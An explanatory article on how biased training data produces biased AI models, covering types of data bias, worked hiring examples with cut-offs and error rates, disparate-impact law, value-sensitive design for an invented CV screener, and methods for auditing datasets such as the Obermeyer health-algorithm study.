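# Finding and correcting data bias in AI models: value-sensitive design, counterfactual tests and third-party audits

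## How a biased dataset produces a biased model

A dataset is biased when the way people gathered, labelled or filtered it makes a model trained on it treat some groups of people worse. Whether the model is a short formula that scores loan applications or a large language model that writes text, most of its behaviour comes from examples, so faults in the examples tend to cause faults in its decisions. Employers, lenders and courts already rely on such models, which makes data bias a legal problem as well as a statistical one. Someone has to find the fault, repair it and convince people outside the company that the repair worked.

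A training set is the examples from which a model learns. Suppose a company wants software to sort job applications and has kept 1,000 old ones. Each record holds some features, such as years of experience and a test score, and a label, which is the recorded answer the model must predict ("was hired" or "was not hired"). Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its predictions closer to the labels over the whole set. Language models need no hand-written labels for most of their training, because they learn to predict the next word, which the text itself supplies. Training does not check whether a label was fair, or even correct. Because it reduces the total error over all records, a group with few records has little effect on the result.

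A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law or the designers forbid unfair treatment. For US employment, the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), issued with other federal agencies, lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information. Deleting the attribute from the records often fails to prevent bias because of proxies, which are other recorded features that carry information about it. A postcode can carry information about race where neighbourhoods are segregated. A first name usually indicates a person's sex, so a model that is never given applicants' sex can still learn to mark down those called Emily.

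### Four ways for data to go wrong

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, gave the faults names that later papers have adopted. The simplest is representation bias, in which the sample holds too few people of some kind. Suppose a bank trains a voice-login system on 9,500 recordings of customers under 70 and 500 of customers over 70. The system could fail on every recording of an older customer and still be right 95% of the time. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) reports that models usually perform poorly on the under-represented group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes another risk, that a lopsided sample can create a correlation that does not exist in the world. If the only older sales staff in a firm's records worked there in the year its main product failed, a model may well predict that older people sell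 badly. Collecting more records helps in both cases.

Collecting more data does not help when the labels record past discrimination. If a firm's managers turned down qualified women for twenty years, the label "was hired" accurately records their decisions, and a model that learns to predict it well learns to discriminate in the same way. The model will also score well on the standard test, which compares its predictions with labels held back from training, because those labels come from the same managers. Researchers call this historical bias, and *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) notes that it arises even with flawless measurement and sampling. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* defines it as a case where some variable depends on a sensitive characteristic although in principle it should not. Deciding whether a variable should depend on such a characteristic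 requires a moral judgement, which statistics from the dataset cannot provide.

A measurement can also mean different things for different groups. Suppose an employer gives every applicant a timed online test. For most people, the time taken is some indication of their skill, but for a blind applicant it also depends on how well the test page works with screen-reading software. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, classifies this as measurement bias, which covers proxies that capture the intended quality poorly or that people compute inconsistently across groups. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the long-standing question in US civil rights law for such cases is whether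 the screening device measures what the job requires.

The problem is older than machine learning. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) report a growing consensus that cognitive tests for job applicants have some power to predict performance but often disadvantage minority candidates who perform similarly to white colleagues on the job. Psychologists call it "predictive bias" when a test systematically over- or under-predicts performance for one group.

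A language model can learn bias from text even though nobody chose the labels and no single bad decision is responsible. Suppose that in a large collection of writing, sentences about nurses continue with "she" nine times out of ten. A model trained to predict the next word will give "she" a high probability after "the nurse said that", which accurately describes the collection. But if an employer uses the model to rank applicants for a nursing post, the same association may lower the ranking of an applicant called Daniel. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* counts stereotypes as historical bias, which seems right because the text reflects, more or less faithfully, the world that produced it.

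Some faults come from how people build, evaluate or deploy a model rather than from its data. Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm, and four of them arise at these stages. One of the four, aggregation bias, is easily mistaken for a data problem. It arises when developers fit a single model to groups for which the same features mean different things. An invented example shows how it combines with a shortage of records.

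### One cut-off for two groups

An employer has records of 1,000 past applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. Each record has a test score and a correct label, "qualified" or "not qualified". In both groups the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so there are nine members of A and one member of B at each point on the scale. Members of A are qualified if they score 60 or more. Members of B are qualified if they score 50 or more, perhaps because the test uses vocabulary less familiar to them and understates what they can do. A simple model picks one cut-off score and accepts everyone at or above it.

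Training will put the cut-off at 60, where the model makes the fewest errors. At that cut-off it is 99% accurate, and its only errors are rejecting the 10 qualified members of B who score between 50 and 60. Lowering the cut-off by one point would accept one more qualified member of B but also nine unqualified members of A, making eight more errors overall. For any cut-off *t* between 50 and 60, the number of errors is 9(60 − *t*) + (*t* − 50), or 490 − 8*t*, which is smallest at 60. Going above 60 or below 50 only adds errors in both groups.

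The natural remedy is to balance the data. With 500 records from each group, every point on the scale has five members of A and five of B, and the sum becomes 5(60 − *t*) + 5(*t* − 50), which equals 50 for any value of *t*.

| Records (A / B) | Cut-off | Unqualified members of A accepted | Qualified members of B rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 50 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 900 / 100 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
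| 900 / 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 / 500 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 500 / 500 | 55 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 500 / 500 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The balanced dataset still produces errors, but every cut-off from 50 to 60, including the old one of 60, now gives the same minimum number of them. The choice among these cut-offs therefore depends on a designer's decision or on how the software happens to break ties. The best available overall accuracy drops from 99% to 95% because the group that the test mismeasures now makes up half the file, so anybody who looked only at that figure would think the change had done harm. The tie also depends on exact balance. With 501 records of A and 499 of B, a cut-off of 60 again gives the fewest errors.

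Two cut-offs, 60 for A and 50 for B, would get every case right, but the employer would have to look up each applicant's group and hold the groups to different standards. US law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which means applying one rule to everybody that falls more heavily on one group. An employer must justify a rule that has a disparate impact as job-related and necessary to the business. As Raghavan and colleagues summarise the law, explicitly different treatment by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin is illegal, so the employer could not use the two cut-offs if A and B were races. The employer could instead look for a better test that identifies the capable applicants who score between 50 and 60 on this one. Reshuffling the existing records would not produce such a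 test, because the flaw is in the measurement.

### Measures that disagree

Tests for disparate impact usually start from selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC (1978) adopted with three other agencies, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group under a process that does not name the group. If an employer selects 40% of one group and 30% of another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold.

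The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the gap is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small. With ten applicants from a group, selecting four instead of three raises the ratio from 0.75 to 1.0 in the example just given. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group, while other statutes cover age and disability. Software companies have adopted it despite these limits. When Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of automated hiring assessments in April 2019, three mentioned the rule by name.

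The official standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. In June 2026 Justice Department lawyers argued, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the 1978 guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional. They reasoned that liability for unequal results, regardless of intent, pushes employers to make decisions by race to equalize those results. The federal personnel office, OPM, then struck the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC also planned to rescind them, with a final rule projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Disparate impact itself is written into the Civil Rights Act, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue under it. Auditors can also still calculate the impact ratio, even if the guidelines' threshold is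 dropped.

At a cut-off of 60, the invented employer's model selects 360 of the 900 members of group A and 40 of the 100 members of group B. Both selection rates are 40%, so the impact ratio is 1.0 and the model passes the four-fifths rule. But all the wrongful rejections fall on group B. The model accepts all 360 qualified members of A and rejects 10 of the 50 qualified members of B. The false rejection rate, which is the share of a group's qualified members whom the model rejects, is therefore zero for A and 20% for B.

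Moving the cut-off to 50 again selects both groups at equal rates, 50% each, and accepts everyone who is qualified. But it also accepts 90 of the 540 unqualified members of A, one in six, and no unqualified members of B. The two separate cut-offs make no mistakes but have the lowest impact ratio, exactly 0.8, because they select 40% of A and 50% of B. If members of B had been qualified from 49 up, error-free decisions would have failed the four-fifths rule. In general, error-free decisions select each group at the rate at which its members are qualified, so when those rates differ, selection cannot be both equal and error-free.

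A conflict of this kind arose over COMPAS, a program courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) recount the dispute in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool was fair because it was about equally accurate for all ethnic groups. ProPublica held that equal accuracy was not enough if the serious errors, both false alarms and missed detections, fell more often on one group than on another. The two sides were using different measures of fairness, and better data on reoffending would not by itself have settled which one mattered. Simon and colleagues also cite a count of more than twenty definitions of fairness in AI research.

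Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter, and to whom, before measuring any of them. Value-sensitive design is a method for doing this by identifying the people a technology affects and turning their values into requirements. Counterfactual tests check only whether the output changes when the personal attribute alone changes. Such a test would find nothing in the employer's model, because a member of B with a score of 55 would still be rejected if their group were changed to A (though the formal definition of counterfactual fairness also includes any effect of the attribute on the score itself). Whether a third-party auditor can confirm a company's claims depends on what the auditor gets to see. Raghavan and colleagues, working from public websites, could not identify the faults of any particular model. An auditor who receives each applicant's group and outcome can calculate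 the impact ratio of 1.0, but not the 20% false rejection rate, which requires knowing which of the rejected applicants were qualified.

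## Deciding which differences count as bias: value-sensitive design

The employer in the invented example could have equal selection rates or error-free decisions but not both. Value-sensitive design is a method for making such choices deliberately, preferably before anyone trains a model. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington developed it in the 1990s in response to the rapid spread of computers. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) define a value as "what is important to people in their lives" and focus mainly on moral values. They want designers to judge a system by these values as well as by its reliability, efficiency and correctness.

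Bias was an early subject of this work. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it discriminates against some people systematically and unfairly. A CV screener that rejects good applicants at random is not biased in this sense, because its errors are not systematic. A screener that always prefers licensed drivers for a driving job is not biased either, because the preference is fair.

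Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias into three types by where it comes from, and Simon and colleagues think these types are still useful for machine learning. Pre-existing bias comes from individuals or society and exists before the system does, as when past recruiters preferred men. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, or from forcing human qualities into numbers, as when a screener measures leadership by counting job titles. Emergent bias appears once the system is in use, because knowledge or values have changed or because the real users differ from the ones the designers imagined. For example, a screener built for one country may start to receive diplomas from another. Simon and colleagues report a complaint that research on fairness in machine learning concentrates on pre-existing bias and neglects the other two types. A team that looks only for old prejudices in its training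 data will miss them too.

The method combines three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat and mix. Conceptual investigation is desk work to identify whom the system affects, which values are at stake and how those values might conflict. Empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys, observation and experiments to learn how people understand those values and what they do in practice. For example, a recruiter may say that career breaks do not matter but still skip every CV that has one. Technical investigation involves examining how a technology's features support or hinder a value, or designing new features to support it.

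### The steps, applied to a CV screener

Friedman and colleagues recommend a sequence of steps, though they say no checklist is enough to guide the work. Suppose a supermarket chain receives 20,000 CVs a year for its management traineeships. It wants a model to pick the 4,000 most promising for recruiters to read, and it plans to train the model on ten years of its recruiters' decisions.

The team begins by writing down its own position, including the values the project officially supports and the backgrounds of the people doing the work. Researchers on a project about the Rwandan genocide tribunal, for example, described their professions and where they came from, and declared their independence from the Rwandan government and the United Nations. At the supermarket chain, management wants to save recruiters' time and treat applicants fairly. All five team members went straight from university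 into technical jobs. They record this because it may explain why none of them had questioned the idea that a CV gap signals low commitment.

Next they list the stakeholders. Direct stakeholders, here the recruiters, use the system. Indirect stakeholders do not use it but feel its effects. Applicants are the most important of these, and store staff matter considerably less. One person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder, such as a recruiter who applies for a traineeship. Friedman and colleagues advise listing as many indirect groups as possible, then giving priority to those the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. They also ask designers to justify leaving a group out. *About VSD*, a short statement on the method's website, mentions a set of tokens for mapping stakeholders, including excluded ones. For the screener, the excluded stakeholders might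 be people who apply on paper at a store and whose details never reach the dataset.

The team then writes down benefits and harms for each group and matches the harms to values.

| Stakeholders | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Value at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters (direct) | Fewer CVs to read | Blame for rejections they did not make | Accountability |
| Applicants (indirect) | Quicker replies | Rejection of qualified people without a human reader | Freedom from bias |
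| Applicants with a disability or career break (indirect) | Less exposure to one recruiter's prejudices | Low scores for gaps due to illness or caring | Freedom from bias, privacy |
| Store staff (indirect) | Shorter vacancies | Managers who all have similar backgrounds | Human welfare |

The table so far contains only what five engineers could think of, so they need to ask other people. They can do this through interviews, and mock-ups help because people find it easier to react to something concrete. Researchers studying the security of heart implants showed patients mock-ups of possible safeguards, including a bracelet and a tattoo carrying the device's password. The supermarket team could show past applicants a mock rejection letter that gives the model's reasons. Suppose a woman who spent three years caring for her father says she would accept rejection for lack of experience but not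 for the gap in her work history, and several others agree. The team would then add career breaks to the list of differences to check, although US employment law does not list them as a protected attribute.

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on such conversations. The founders published a list of thirteen values for designers to consider, including freedom from bias, privacy and accountability, while others prefer to start from what stakeholders say. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, find gaps in both approaches. A list can omit a value that matters in a particular setting. Stakeholders can fail to put an important value into words, and designers can fail to find the right stakeholders. Using both approaches seems sensible. Friedman and colleagues also warn that junior staff may have little control over a system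 and good reason to keep quiet about it. If the head of recruitment chose the screener, somebody from outside the department should interview the recruiters and keep their names out of the notes.

Each important value then needs a working definition of a few sentences. The team might define freedom from bias to mean that an applicant who meets the written requirements of the job has the same chance of reaching a recruiter whatever their sex, race, age or disability, and whether or not they have taken a career break. Because this definition concerns only qualified applicants, the natural measure is the false rejection rate. If the team had written that every group should have the same chance of reaching a recruiter, the natural measure would have been the impact ratio.

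To compare error rates by race or disability, the company needs data that some applicants would rather not give. Friedman and colleagues advise treating such a conflict between values as a limit on the range of acceptable designs, and only rarely as a straight choice of one value over another. The company could demand the information from everyone, guess race from surnames, or use a voluntary form that neither the model nor the recruiters see.

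One technique for narrowing the options is value dams and flows. Designers first drop any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects (a dam), then favour the remaining options that many people like (a flow). Projects have used a threshold of about 7–10% for the dams, though Friedman and colleagues call the right figure an open question. If 6 of 60 people strongly object to guessing race from surnames, designers drop that option. But the rule can fail small minorities. If only three of the 60 are disabled and all three strongly object to a feature, they are just 5% of the total, so designers keep it. Counting objections within each group would avoid this problem.

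Finally, the team turns values into requirements. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend a hierarchy with the value at the top, a norm below it and technical requirements at the bottom, so that anyone can trace a detail of the software back to the reason for it. For the screener, the value is freedom from bias, and the norm that follows from it is that a career break must not count against an applicant. So the technical requirement is that the model receive an applicant's years of relevant experience but not the dates of each job.

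### The written specification

The method does not prescribe a standard format for its result. A useful specification for a team testing a model for bias would settle at least the following points.

| Item | Entry for the CV screener |
|---|---|
| Groups to compare | Groups by sex, race and disability; under 40 against 40 and over; a career break of a year or more against none |
| Harm to measure | No recruiter reads the CV of a qualified applicant |
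| Permitted uses of each attribute | Sex, race, disability and age: testing only, from the voluntary form. Career breaks: testing only, from job dates. Names, postcodes and job dates: hidden from the model |
| Measure | False rejection rate, with the impact ratio as a second check |
| Threshold | No group's false rejection rate more than five percentage points above the lowest for that attribute; no impact ratio below 0.8 |
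| Who decides when values conflict | A panel of one recruiter, one elected staff representative and one outside disability adviser, which votes, gives written reasons and can switch the screener off |

Recruiters could estimate the false rejection rate by reading a random tenth of the rejected CVs, with names hidden, and judging them against the written requirements. Their judgements may still reflect some of the old bias, but the model's decision will not influence them.

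Suppose 5,000 CVs arrive in one quarter, 2,000 from women and 3,000 from men. The model passes 380 women, of whom recruiters judge 300 qualified, and 620 men, of whom they judge 500 qualified. The recruiters also check a tenth of the rejected CVs, 162 from women and 238 from men, and find ten qualified people of each sex. This implies that the model wrongly rejected about 100 of 400 qualified women, or 25%, and about 100 of 600 qualified men, or 17%. The gap of eight points exceeds the five-point limit. But the selection rates are 19% for women and 20.7% for men, so a company that had chosen the impact ratio as its measure would have found no problem, because the ratio is 0.92, above the 0.8 threshold.

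Each of these estimates rests on only ten CVs, so the gap could be due to chance. If the same proportions held over a full year, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The specification should therefore also state how much data the panel needs before it acts. The method does not produce the five-point limit, so somebody has to choose it and defend it.

### Models that change after release

Umbrello and van de Poel argue that value-sensitive design needs changes to work for machine learning. They imagine a tax department that trains a neural network to pick out returns for fraud checks. The designers can forbid ethnicity as an input, along with proxies such as postcodes. The network may still learn to behave as though it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can find by inspecting it. Umbrello and van de Poel call this bias emergent. They use the word a little more broadly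 than the 1996 paper did, to include bias that arises from the way the model learns as well as from a new context of use.

They first propose placing a set of ready-made norms for AI between the values and the requirements. They take these norms from *How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020), which identifies seven factors, supported by 27 example projects. Under one factor, designers should remove irrelevant variables and proxies from the data. Under another, they should state requirements that the system could fail in a test, and release the system in small steps.

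They also separate the values a design should promote, which become goals to pursue as far as possible, from those it must respect, which become constraints. In the supermarket's case, saving recruiters' time is a goal and the five-point limit is a constraint, so no amount of saved time can justify breaking the limit. Umbrello and van de Poel look to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals for the values to promote, though these seem only distantly related to a supermarket's hiring software.

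The last change, which extends the method over the system's whole life, is probably the most useful for data bias. Designers keep watching for unintended effects and return to the earlier steps when they find some. If the supermarket chain retrains its screener every year on recruiters' latest decisions, the new data will contain few of the people the model wrongly rejected, because recruiters will mostly have seen CVs it had already passed. Retraining will then have little chance of correcting the mistake. The random tenth of rejected CVs supplies some of the missing examples. A model that nobody retrains can also develop problems if the applicants change, for example if many start writing their CVs with the same chatbot.

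Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the process by applying it to a German app that collected health data from smartphones and smartwatches during the COVID-19 pandemic. They did this after the app's release. The exercise shows how the steps would sort concerns about privacy or discrimination, but it cannot show that following them would have produced a better app.

### Studies of the method in use

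There is reasonable evidence that consulting stakeholders can change a design. Friedman and colleagues describe a large software organisation that used value dams and flows to choose the features and usage rules of a shared code repository. Another project used the technique on a phone-safety app for parents and teenagers, and identified when the app should not collect certain data about the teenagers or pass it to their parents. Neither case involved a model trained to make decisions about people.

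Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, used value-sensitive design to build a searchable guide that helps machine learning engineers find a remedy once they have noticed an ethical problem in their data or model. Her 23 participants, eight of them students, had between a few months and 15 years of experience. They had just taken part in her experiment on datasheets, documents that describe how a dataset was created. Twelve answered questions about their habits, eleven looked without help for a way to deal with an unbalanced set of face images, six searched an existing fairness toolkit and three tried early drafts of the guide. Some people did more than one task.

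The engineers' comments shaped the guide. One wanted to see the "ingredients" of a technique before its procedure, so each entry lists what the technique requires and then how it works. Two engineers and two technology ethics researchers commented on the finished tool, and Boyd made four changes, such as showing the number of search results. These changes make the guide easier to use, but Boyd did not measure whether anyone who used it built a less biased model, and she writes that her project "won't solve ML bias".

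Her study also shows how easily indirect stakeholders get left out of the empirical work. Boyd set out to protect the people whom models make decisions about, but she worked out their interests from published research and recruited only people who work with machine learning. Her table of benefits and harms is still perceptive. For instance, she notes that protecting under-represented groups may require collecting more sensitive data about them, the same conflict the supermarket's team faced.

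*Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) examines whether existing toolkits for responsible AI already reflect the method. The researchers ran four online workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers, aged 22 to 32. The participants first matched the 20 cards of a Nokia toolkit to the founders' list of values, and agreed with the research team on 17 cards. On the other three, the team had chosen accountability, while the participants chose informed consent, universal usability and human welfare. Even people with similar training can attach different values to the same instruction, which is a good reason to write definitions down.

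The participants then used both the Nokia toolkit and a seven-card toolkit from MIT to list ways of making a fictional health chatbot responsible. They came up with 153 ideas using the Nokia cards and 77 using the MIT cards, and the Nokia cards led to more ideas whichever toolkit people used first. But Nokia's set had almost three times as many cards and produced fewer ideas per card. The count also doesn't measure how many ideas would have made the chatbot safer. Some of the complaints were more informative. One participant, tired of being asked whether the team had considered this or that, replied, "no, and I didn't have time to". Another thought the Nokia tool would praise any answer. A specification with a measure and a threshold is harder to satisfy with empty answers.

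Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, offer a more detailed method for turning values into checks. They arrange eleven values in a circle, with related ones side by side and competing ones opposite each other. A team selects its values, breaks each one into criteria, and chooses a number, a working practice or a document as evidence for each criterion. It then identifies the stakeholders who should discuss conflicts between the values and decides how to present the evidence to each of them.

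Yurrita and colleagues use the example of an invented life insurer that wants its model to be explainable and its medical records private. Some techniques explain a decision by comparing the applicant with people in the training data, which could expose those people's records. The circle makes the clash easy to see, but the insurer still has to negotiate a solution. For fairness, the framework lists eight definitions and the error rates behind them, and deliberately sets no thresholds. The framework would help the supermarket's team fill in the "measure" line of its specification, but not the "threshold" line.

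### Objections and replies

The main philosophical weakness of value-sensitive design is that it has no theory for ranking values. Friedman and colleagues concede that how to balance competing values "is not obvious", and say that the method provides a process for working on the conflict. This process can give weight to preferences that deserve none. If recruiters value colleagues who remind them of themselves, an interviewer studying the recruiters' values will record that preference along with the rest. Umbrello and van de Poel acknowledge that what stakeholders value may lack ethical importance, and argue that designers must also judge from a moral point of view which values to uphold. They borrow four values from a European Union expert group: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

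This reply solves only part of the problem. Treating fairness as a constraint ranks it above saving time, but doesn't settle which measure of fairness to use when two conflict, such as equal selection rates and equal error rates. Simon and colleagues note that people can contest any attempt to turn fairness into a formula, and they value the method for bringing philosophers, lawyers and social scientists into the argument. The method also leaves a record of which measure was chosen and why. An applicant or auditor who disagrees with the supermarket's five-point limit can therefore challenge the panel's reasons, which they couldn't do if a programmer had picked the measure without telling anyone.

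In practice, a company can consult people and then ignore them. The founders' advice on power differences is meant to let people speak without risk, not to give them a vote. Even those who build the models may have little say. One of Boyd's engineers, talking about the Challenger space shuttle disaster, said that an engineer facing a management deadline is "a cog in the machine". Umbrello and van de Poel warn of ethical white-washing, in which a company uses fine-sounding values to legitimise a system that violates basic principles.

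Boyd's answer is to work with the powerful on behalf of the people their systems affect, while others press for regulation or refuse to build harmful systems. She also found that engineers were more comfortable presenting fairness to their managers as a quality issue than as a moral one. Managers may therefore be more receptive to "The model misses a quarter of qualified women" than to an appeal to justice. The objection is still strong, though, because the effect of the consultation depends on whether the company treats the results as binding. An outsider can check whether anyone apart from the project's managers can stop the release, and whether the records contain a feature that the company dropped because stakeholders objected.

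By October 2017, a Google Scholar search for the method's name returned more than 3,500 works. But the studies by Boyd and by Sadek and colleagues are small and qualitative, and Yurrita and colleagues rely on an invented case. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, which applies the method to machine learning in elections, also explores what stakeholders think. None of the four compares a model's selection rates or error rates with and without value-sensitive design, so they don't show that the method reduces measured bias. The founders' motto, "progress, not perfection", is a fair reply to anyone who demands a flawless method, but it isn't evidence of progress.

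A direct test of value-sensitive design would give two teams the same hiring data, have only one team follow the method, and compare the resulting models. The organisers would need a measure of bias to decide which model was less biased, but choosing that measure is a large part of the method's purpose. They could avoid relying on a single measure by publishing several for both models and asking applicants from the affected groups which model they would rather be assessed by.

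## Inspecting the dataset

Once the supermarket's team has written down which groups to compare and which harm to measure, it can examine the ten years of recruiters' decisions it plans to train on. It should check who is in the data, how many records each combined group has, whether the labels are equally accurate across groups, which features act as proxies for group membership, and what somebody removed before the team saw the file.

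### Who is in the data

The team starts by comparing each group's share of the records with its share of the people the model will serve. The second share depends on whom the team counts. Women might be 40% of this year's applicants but 60% of the chain's junior staff, who could apply and mostly don't. Applicants are the natural comparison because they are the people the screener sorts. But if something about the traineeship discourages women from applying, comparing the records only with applicants won't reveal it, so the team should record both figures.

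Groups that combine attributes, such as race and sex, need their own count because errors can concentrate in them. *Gender Shades*, a facial recognition study cited by Boyd, found error rates as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and below 1% for lighter-skinned men. Each added attribute also leaves fewer records in a group. Suppose a file holds 10,000 records, with women making up 40% of every racial group, people aged 55 or over making up 5%, and one applicant in five qualified.

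| Racial group's share of the file | Records | Women | Women aged 55+ | Qualified women aged 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6,000 | 2,400 | 120 | 24 |
| 13% | 1,300 | 520 | 26 | about 5 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 2 | fewer than 1 |

The team's measure, the false rejection rate, covers only qualified people, so the last column matters most. With five qualified people, one wrongful rejection moves the rate by 20 percentage points. The team can merge age bands, though this may hide a problem that affects only the oldest applicants. Otherwise it has to collect more records or report that the group is too small to judge.

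Dividing a real dataset by just two attributes, such as gender and origin, can leave some groups with few examples. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted the people named in samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models. An average sample mentioned 85,276 Western men, 22,185 Western women, 15,272 men of post-colonial origin and 5,292 women of post-colonial origin, so the smallest group had 4% of the mentions.

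### Whether the labels are equally accurate

Counting records doesn't show whether their labels are right, so the team can have new reviewers reread a sample of old CVs from each group, using the same blind method it plans for the screener's rejections. If they overturn 5% of the rejections of men and 15% of the rejections of women, the labels are less accurate for women. A separate measure of what the labels are meant to capture, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a CV, is a better check where one exists.

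The best-known check of this kind is in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems were applying tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm calculated each patient's risk score from insurance claims, without using race as an input. The hospital in the study automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile for this help.

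The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, including diagnoses, laboratory results, costs and self-reported race. Patients with equal scores should have been about equally ill, but at the 97th percentile Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer cut-off by swapping healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

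To find the cause, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with its training label, the next year's total cost of care. The algorithm predicted this cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. That left the label itself as the likely cause. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers, including transport, poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' own behaviour. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

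They tested this diagnosis by training three new models on the same records, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked as most at risk.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
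| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching from the cost label to the health label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those identified, but it found fewer of the most expensive patients. A hospital that wanted only to control spending could still defend the cost label, so the choice depends on what the programme is for. Doctors, who had the final say on enrolment, corrected little of the bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random among people with similar scores.

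The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A trial version with the same inputs, but a label that combined health and cost, cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. That figure comes from past records, so it doesn't measure how patients fared under a changed algorithm. The researchers and the manufacturer began an unpaid collaboration to build a better label into a later release. The researchers also offered free help to anyone wanting to remove bias from other health algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, a publication of the NIHCM foundation, which funded the study.

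### Features that reveal a protected attribute

Some proxies are less obvious than a postcode or a first name. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) notes that a person's choice of words may reveal their gender or upbringing. A team can search for proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the main model's input features.

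Suppose 3,000 past applicants, 40% of them women, gave their sex on the supermarket's voluntary form. The team trains the second model on 2,000 of them and tests it on the other 1,000. Always guessing "man" would be right about 60% of the time. If the second model is right 62% of the time, the features probably carry little information about sex. If it is right 85% of the time, the screener could in effect infer most applicants' sex from the features. The team then removes one feature at a time, retrains the second model and checks whether accuracy drops. It should also remove features in groups, because some carry much the same information, such as a women's college and a women's football club, and removing only one of them may barely change accuracy.

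A poor second model can miss a proxy that a better one would find, so a low score is only mildly reassuring. Even when the score is high, it may be right to keep the inputs. Years of experience will always predict age, for example, but a management job may require them. The health-care manufacturer's trial version removed most of the measured bias without dropping any inputs.

### When nobody recorded the attribute

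Most of these checks require knowing which group each person belongs to. Companies often lack this information, which also weakens some legally required audits. Companies can ask people for their group, guess it, or calculate the range within which a check's result must lie.

Asking people for their demographic information is the most accurate way to collect it from those who reply, but people who expect discrimination may be more likely to leave the form blank. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 800 state their sex. The employer selects 120 of the 400 women who replied (30%) and 160 of the 400 men (40%), an impact ratio of 0.75. It also selects 60 of the 200 people who did not reply. If those 200 differ from the rest, 0.75 is the wrong ratio for the full group of applicants.

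The employer can calculate how far the non-replies could distort the comparison between women's and men's selection rates. In the worst case for women, all 60 selected non-repliers are men and all 140 rejected ones are women, so women's selection rate is 0.46 times men's. In the opposite case, it is 1.32 times men's. These bounds need no assumptions about the non-repliers' sex, but they are too wide to show whether women or men did better. Outside information can narrow them. If the employer knew that exactly half the applicants were women, the range would shrink to between 0.55 and 1.13.

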